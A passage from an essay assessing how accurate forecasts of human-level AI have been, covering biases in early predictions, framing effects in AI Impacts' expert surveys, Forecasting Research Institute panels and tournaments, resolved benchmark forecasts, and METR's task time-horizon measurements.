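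At least one of the early predictions may never have been made. In a 1970 *Life* article, Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article was careless in other ways, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The disputed quotation doesn't excuse the early forecasters in general, since Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But it is a reason to check the quotations before using them as evidence that AI scientists forecast badly.

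Even a thorough search would find only what people had chosen to publish. People who expect AI in ten years have an urgent reason to write about it, and publishers have a reason to print it, while people who expect it in 150 years may never bring it up. AI Impacts gives another example in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. If ten people write books about life in 2050, only those who expect AI before then will mention it, so a search for predictions will miss the others.

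The way the searchers recorded predictions added to the problem. Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The database included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's prediction that none would. It also contained several estimates of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. Only the people who chose "within 70 years" appeared, so the number came from the question rather than the group's beliefs. AI Impacts tried to remove such entries from its own version of the database.

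AI Impacts estimated the effect of publication by comparing public statements with polls of similar people, who are asked for their views instead of volunteering them. The median dates in the polls were less than a decade later. A larger bias could come from who joins the field. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts reasons that people who already think human-level AI is near are more likely to make a career of building it. AGI researchers' median date was about two decades earlier than other AI researchers', which is consistent with this. But AGI researchers might also have known something the others didn't, and we can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

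Averaging the predictions does not cancel biases like these, because they all shift predictions toward earlier dates. So in 2016 it was reasonable to suspect that the database's central dates, in the 2030s, were too early.

### The central dates in December 2026

Ten years later, the 2030s do not look obviously too early, though they are still earlier than some careful forecasts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster gave 2047 as the year when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. That definition is demanding, and many people in the database were predicting something less difficult.

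Recent revisions have mostly been towards earlier dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* tracks several forecasters and found that everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their own dates had also become slightly earlier. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had, which is a reason to suspect that 2047 is too late.

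If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, the median of a small, biased and partly mislabelled collection will have been about right, but the forecasters would deserve less credit than it seems. Most of the predictions in the edited set date from 2000 to 2012. Over that period, someone who knew nothing about AI and always answered "in 25 years" would have given dates from 2025 to 2037. That range includes every median from 2030 to 2037 that Armstrong and AI Impacts calculated, even though the same answer was wrong in 1960 and 1970.

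We could learn more from the arrival date about the separate groups, because their medians are further apart. If AI comes in 2035, the medians for AGI researchers and futurists will have been within about four years, while the median for other AI researchers will have been 16 years too late and the median for everyone else 66 years too late. The most accurate groups would then be those whose optimism looked most like a selection effect. If AI comes in 2050, the median for other AI researchers will have been almost exactly right, and the median for AGI researchers 17 years too early.

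## Are AI researchers' survey answers consistent?

We can already check whether AI researchers contradict themselves when they predict human-level AI, even though we can't score their predictions until it arrives. If a doctor gives a patient a 20% chance of heart failure on Monday and a 60% chance on Friday, with no new information, at least one of those judgments is poor, whatever happens to the patient.

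### Scoring judges without the right answers

In 2003 Shanteau and the psychologist David Weiss turned this idea into a score, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index. A good judge should respond differently to different cases, and similarly to the same case when it comes up again. The index combines the two in a ratio:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much the judge's answers vary between different cases. Inconsistency is how much they vary when the judge sees the same case more than once. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, calculate both as mean squares, a standard measure of variation. Suppose two doctors each estimate the risk of heart failure for two patients, and later do it again without recognising them:

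| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 20%, then 30% | 70%, then 80% | 50 |
| Doctor B | 20%, then 60% | 40%, then 80% | 0.5 |

Doctor A clearly tells the patients apart, while Doctor B's estimates vary more from day to day than between patients. Consistency alone would not be enough, because a doctor who gave an estimate of 50% for every patient would be perfectly consistent, but the estimates would be useless.

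A low index shows that a judge is poor, but a judge with a high index may still be inaccurate. Doctor A would still score 50 if Patient 1 turned out to have heart failure and Patient 2 didn't. Weiss and colleagues warn that the index can mislead when a judge consistently responds to something irrelevant. For example, an astrologer who always made one forecast for Leos and another for Virgos would score very well.

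Weiss and colleagues tried the index on two tasks where they knew the right answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted at a target. People's rankings on the index correlated with their rankings on accuracy at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. Closeness to the group's average answer correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.70 and 0.89), but this measure would fail if the whole group made the same mistake.

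Nobody can calculate the index from a typical AI survey, because each respondent answers each question once. Researchers can instead randomly assign respondents different wordings of the same question. If the groups are large, they will hold much the same views on average, so a big difference between their answers must come from the wording. Such a difference shows that the group's answer is unstable, but not which individuals would contradict themselves.

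### Polls before 2016

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how many years it would take for computers to reach adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the results. Nobody chose five years, and the figures for 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years were 1, 17, 19 and 25. The paper labels these as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

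On that reading, 29% of those who answered expected human-level AI within 20 years, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) notes that this conflicts with the common belief that early AI researchers were shockingly optimistic. Predictions published before 1980 were much more optimistic than Michie's poll, possibly because people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date.

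Müller and Bostrom ran polls in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming no major disruption to science.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
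| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| 100 highly cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

Participants in the AGI conferences gave 42% of the replies, so the overall median of 2040 depends heavily on who answered. Using the mean instead of the median changes the date even more. The mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and some chose very distant ones.

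Only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said the chance of such a machine would never reach 50%. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of the 123 people who answered said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The two polls asked different people different questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the questions.

### The AI Impacts surveys

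The organisers of AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI assign question wordings at random, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the wording from differences between respondents. The largest published wave took place in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a revised version in a journal in 2025.

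AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) defends the sample against the charge that people with strong opinions were more likely to reply, noting that the invitation described the topic only vaguely, that AI Impacts offered respondents $50, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

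The sample has one known bias that affects the dates. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. A more representative sample would therefore probably have given slightly earlier dates.

Respondents differed widely on when AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task. Adamczewski looked at the answers before any curve-fitting and found that the middle 70% ranged from 7 to 50 years. Yet only 10% of respondents to another question thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing.

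The answers do distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, so researchers evidently did not pick numbers at random. Each respondent considered four of 39 tasks, and the combined forecasts gave all but six at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. They put wiring a new house 17 years away and solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away.

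AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of its survey in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods published that April, still took its main survey date from the 2023 wave.

### Tasks or occupations?

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is possible when machines can do the same for every occupation. For both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider whether the machines could be built, not whether anyone would use them. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that some respondents received the question about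 tasks and others the one about occupations.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. It was decades later in all three published waves:

| Wave | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
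| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These are the years in which the average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, so they may differ from the median respondent's date. But Adamczewski found a similar gap in the raw 2023 answers. When respondents had to name the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years away for tasks and 70 for occupations.

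Several innocent explanations are possible. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. The occupations group had also just considered surgeons, truck drivers and other workers, and had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult examples may have made full automation seem further off. Grace and colleagues add that some people may have taken occupations, but not tasks, to include physical work, or may have predicted when employers would adopt the machines, despite being instructed not to.

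Fear of disruption is unlikely to explain most of the gap. In the unprocessed answers, the median probability was 50% for all tasks within 40 years and 10% for all occupations within 50 years. To hold both views consistently, a person would have to think major disruption was at least 80% likely. If it were less likely, the futures without disruption would by themselves put the probability for all occupations above 10%.

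Different readings of the question are a more plausible explanation. Adamczewski found that answers about occupations formed two clusters. Many respondents thought full automation by 2080 or 2100 was nearly certain, and many others thought it was nearly impossible. The answers about tasks did not split this way. Some people asked about occupations may have been thinking of jobs they believed would always need a human, though the clusters could also reflect real disagreement about AI.

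AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is closer to the direct forecast for tasks (24 years) than to the one for occupations (93 years). However, Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts a similar question from 2012 onwards, and about half of their answers put progress over the past 20 years at 5–10% of the distance. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

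Readers seldom hear about the later date, which is the one for occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He prefers to pool the two sets of answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling makes it harder to cite only the answer that suits an argument. But if the two groups understood their questions differently, 2073 combines dates for two different events.

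### Years or probabilities?

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. It gave half the respondents probabilities and asked for years, such as the year by which AI had a 50% chance of doing every task. It gave the other half periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked for probabilities. Both groups saw the same definition, but the 50% point was 17 years away for those asked for years and 34 years away for those asked for probabilities.

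AI Impacts gives the two groups equal weight, which produced the headline date of 2047 in the 2023 survey. If it had asked everyone for years, the date would have been about 2040, and if it had asked everyone for probabilities, about 2057. Equal weight is a reasonable compromise because Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, but the headline date depends partly on that choice.

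The same thing happens with milestones that are easier to picture. Respondents who were asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. But about 85% of those who were instead asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% chose 2043 or earlier.

A likely explanation is that most respondents had no precise forecast in mind and took a sense of scale from the question. Someone who has never thought about AI in 40 years may answer "50%" to mean "I don't know". The way a question is asked can have a far larger effect when the numbers are unfamiliar. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events.

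Under this explanation, nobody was careless or dishonest, but the dates are still less credible, because a researcher with a well-founded estimate would give much the same answer to either form of the question. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion on the question may be "undefined or unstable", but still thinks combining the answers is useful.

About 7% of participants (196 people) contradicted themselves by giving probabilities that fell over time. The chance that something has happened by 2043 can't be lower than the chance that it has happened by 2033. Seven of them gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so they may have thought they were dividing the total chance between separate periods. Grace and colleagues removed the falling probabilities before calculating the published dates.

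### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

Between the 2016 and 2022 waves, the forecast date for all tasks moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060. By October 2023, fourteen months after the 2022 wave, it had moved to 2047. In those fourteen months, the forecast date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier.

Researchers had good reason to change their minds, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime. Ignoring news like that would have made them worse forecasters. AI Impacts had also expanded its survey from two venues to six, but respondents from the original two held much the same views as the rest, so the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift.

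The forecasts for specific tasks make the shift harder to interpret. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both waves, the dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 moved later. The expected wait for AI that can do everything fell by about a third. If researchers had concluded that all AI progress would be faster, the task dates should have moved more, since the same change would bring a task expected in 2032 forward by two or three years. Perhaps ChatGPT changed researchers' minds mainly about how general AI could become, or perhaps they had never held the distant date firmly and a year of exciting news was enough to move it.

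The 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year difference between the two forms of answer within the 2023 wave, but it is still likely to be a real change in opinion. AI Impacts used both forms in both waves, so any bias from the form of answer should be similar in each. The surveys are therefore better evidence of a shift toward earlier dates than of 2047 as the date researchers expected.

### The 2026 panel

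The most recent large panel forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions the same group of AI experts and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two requirements:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
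- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year in which they expected this agreement if it happened. They did not directly predict when the system would exist. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

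Leaving out the condition makes AGI sound closer than the panel thinks it is. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%. Experts also gave a 75% chance of agreement by 2065 if it came this century, which works out to 60% overall. The overall chance would therefore reach 50% between 2050 and 2065.

Forecasting what a panel will agree on is also different from forecasting AI, since experts might recognise AGI late or keep arguing about it. The institute had already revised the panel's first report, and its post *Introducing LEAP*, because of an error in presenting a question of this kind. Another inconsistency is that a footnote in the 2026 results defines AGI as a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, while the main text uses a different standard.

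Unlike AI Impacts' random wordings, the panel shows how the same people answered the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Most people's answers were fairly stable over the nine months, with 74% staying within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% rising by more than a point and 11% falling by more than a point. Because the larger changes went in both directions, the people who made them either drew opposite lessons from the same news or had no settled view.

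Even a perfectly consistent expert can be very unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts. The rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the experts all agreed.

A few specialists now expect a major milestone much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down substantially (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 10 November 2026). This means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is narrower than outperforming professionals in every non-physical occupation, and Lifland and colleagues had six more months of news than the panel. But they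 also expect an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, so the difference in milestones probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 2027 and 2050.

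## How accurate have experts been on AI forecasts that can be checked?

If Shanteau's conditions matter, AI researchers should be much better at forecasting next year's test scores than the date of human-level AI. Someone forecasting a test score can look up earlier scores, learn the result within about a year, and then try again. Enough of these forecasts can now be checked to show how good people are at making them.

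Besides calibration, forecasters can be judged by the direction of their errors (whether AI progressed faster or slower than they expected) and by their relative skill (whether they beat other people, or a simple rule such as "the trend will continue"). A forecaster whose guesses are always a little low can still be well calibrated, if their ranges are wide enough, and can still beat everyone else.

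### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

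Four of them were about well-known tests of AI. MATH consists of competition problems in mathematics, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

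| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. In *AI forecasting two years in*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt reported that forecasters on the website Hypermind had also underestimated AI's test scores earlier, two years in a row. At one point their median forecast for the MMLU test was 72.5%, although Steinhardt thought that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

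The specialists' advantage on AI did not make them better forecasters overall. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the specialists more so. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The specialists had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, where they were more accurate. Their better AI forecasts may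 therefore owe as much to optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI.

Individual specialists and superforecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and such rules do well on these questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

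### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better when they looked only one year ahead. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the year's progress in AI for a survey by the website AI Digest. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% of them said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Participants also expected unusually fast progress, with half predicting that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

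The survey opened around the time OpenAI announced o3, which did much better than earlier models on some of the tests. The starting scores below include o3's results. The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
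| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

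On the five tests, the median forecast was very close twice, too low twice and too high once. It was more accurate than a forecast of no change on every question except the one about public opinion. The comparison doesn't show whether the forecasters would have beaten someone who simply extended the trend.

The forecasters were well calibrated on the tests. Across all five, about 81% of their ranges contained the result, almost exactly the intended 80%. The energy experts' cost forecasts were much less well calibrated. But giving a range was optional, and the forecasters who gave one may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the figure for that test may be out of date.

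Forecasters were furthest off on revenue, partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure was already out of date. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That explanation fits Shanteau's conditions on objective analysis and decision aids.

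The respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The respondents' average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time.

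AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* launched the next round of the survey, but its questions run to the end of the year.

### What the expert panel expected of 2026

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have mostly been too cautious. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with later events. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, which was well above average, but AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

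One of the panel's forecasts was nearly reached before the survey closed. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The institute notes that on 8 May, with three days of the survey left, the testing organisation METR added a model that could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

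Mathematics surprised the panel most. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median answers were 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. They answered in August and September 2025, when they could already have known about the Olympiad result. Just over a year later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The panel underestimated what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it. But most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

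### Milestones from the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' 2016 survey allows a longer test, because it collected researchers' forecasts for 32 specific tasks as well as for human-level AI. In February 2023, Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked which of these tasks AI had mastered. By his estimate, the researchers had expected AI to master about nine by then, and it had mastered ten.

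The researchers forecast the overall pace of progress about right. Levermore scored the forecasts by squared error, where lower is better, and the researchers' median forecasts scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. Someone who expected nine successes but didn't know which nine could have given every task a 28% chance and scored about 0.22, hardly worse than the researchers. Levermore's method was somewhat unfair to them because it rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within five years and 50% within ten, he counted 10%. But their knowledge of individual tasks clearly did not help them much.

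The score also depends on disputed judgments about what AI had done. One milestone was to beat professional game testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The median forecast was 2026. In 2020 DeepMind announced a program that beat a human baseline on all 57 games in the usual test, and Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought this was probably enough to meet the milestone. Levermore marked it as not reached in 2023. Counting it as reached would worsen the researchers' score from 0.21 to about 0.24, which is little better than answering 50% to everything.

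By 2026 the median dates for 28 of the 32 tasks had passed. Two of the remaining four tasks were in mathematics. Researchers surveyed in 2016 thought it would take 35 years for AI to win the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, and 50 years for it to prove theorems good enough for top journals. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers still expected such theorems to take 22 years, until 2045. The researchers' date for solving problems like the Millennium Prize Problems moved from 2050 in that survey to about 2054 in the next one, in December 2024, according to Todd.

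AI passed both milestones in 2026. In July several systems got perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, as *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports, and AI agents were proving or refuting open conjectures. By October AI had solved hundreds of open problems, and the Riemann proof followed in November. Alpöge guided that work for months, so it might not count if the survey question is read as requiring AI to work alone. Even so, a date in the 2050s looks more than twenty years too late.

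These mathematical forecasts are a poor guide to researchers' general accuracy, because the only errors we can detect so far are forecasts that were too late. A forecast of 2050 is too late if the event has already happened, but we can't show that it was too early until 2050 has passed. The long-range forecasts that have resolved will therefore mostly have underestimated progress, even if the forecasters were unbiased. Levermore avoided this problem by checking all 32 tasks on the same date, and found that the predicted pace was about right.

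### People who expected too much

Some forecasters have been too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several, including Elon Musk, who said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models, such as o3, would solve a Millennium problem that year, and none did.

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July. The scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median forecasts, so they had expected some delay.

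Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. They were still more accurate over the past 18 months than superforecasters, AI researchers or the public. Company leaders have an interest in promising fast progress, but they also see unreleased models. Both would lead them to forecast earlier dates than other people, and we can't tell from a period of fast progress how much of the difference came from each.

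### How many tests is that?

Dozens of questions have resolved, but they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. AI companies use the same methods and the same growing supply of computing power to improve their models at mathematics, programming and reading. When progress speeds up, revenue and scores on nearly every test rise together.

Todd says this affected his own forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or fall back to the older trend, and he often chose a number halfway between the two. Progress stayed fast, so many of his forecasts were too low for the same reason, and many would have been too high if progress had slowed.

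How strongly the tournament favours the specialists over the superforecasters depends on whether its four results were independent. The specialists gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so that result favours the specialists by a factor of about 3.7. The factors for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these factors, and the evidence that specialists are better at forecasting AI would be about 65 to 1. If all four depended on whether AI progress was fast between 2022 and 2025, together they provide little more evidence than one result, or between 2 and 4 to 1.

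The same caution applies to the good calibration in the 2025 survey. Its 684 ranges were checked against only five test results, all from the same year. If AI had improved much faster or slower in 2025, most of those ranges could have been wrong.

### From test scores to dates

Accuracy on near-term questions has so far not shown whose dates for human-level AI to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought AI and other threats would be by 2100.

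One reason is that people can agree on benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away, while Lifland expects it much sooner. Epoch AI attributes much of their disagreement to different views on how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI.

This also limits what we can infer from forecasters having underestimated AI. Suppose that in 2025 two researchers both expected human-level AI in 20 years. One thought that the kind of improvement tests measure would be enough to reach it. The other thought that such improvement would account for only the first four years, and that the other sixteen depended on abilities that no test captured. If scores then improve twice as fast as both expected, the first should cut the wait to 10 years, but the second only to 18. Both are equally surprised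 by the scores, and the test results don't show which of them was right about how much depends on abilities the tests miss.

Skill at forecasting AI's abilities may also not extend to the other things that affect when human-level AI arrives. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would become agents, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. *AI 2027* likewise predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. This looks like the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein described. A government could delay human-level AI by years, and someone who is good at extrapolating test scores may not be able to predict whether that will happen.

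A few forecasts that bear more directly on human-level AI will resolve soon. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AI with human breadth exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

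## Have the conditions for forecasting AI improved since 2012?

In 2012, people forecasting human-level AI had little feedback, repetition or objective analysis, and few decision aids. Few of them broke the problem into parts. Forecasters now have much better ways to measure and predict the steps towards human-level AI.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

Objective measurement has improved the most. A test score doesn't show how close AI is to doing a person's work, so METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, though the AI usually works several times faster. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

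METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs an AI model on each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on tasks of any length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is shorter.

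OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 the best models had horizons of about an hour, and METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

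Someone who extended the seven-month trend in March 2025 would have expected a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026, and would not have expected 27 hours until December 2027. The simplest available forecast was therefore about a year too slow. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but even a rough comparison would have been impossible in 2012.

For software tasks, forecasters now have something like the soil judge's laboratory. But METR warns that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. METR's test tasks are mostly technical and clearly specified, and the people it timed were new to them, like freelancers on their first day. Real jobs often depend on knowing one's colleagues and the project's history, and seldom come with a program that can grade the work.

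### Longer tasks are harder to measure

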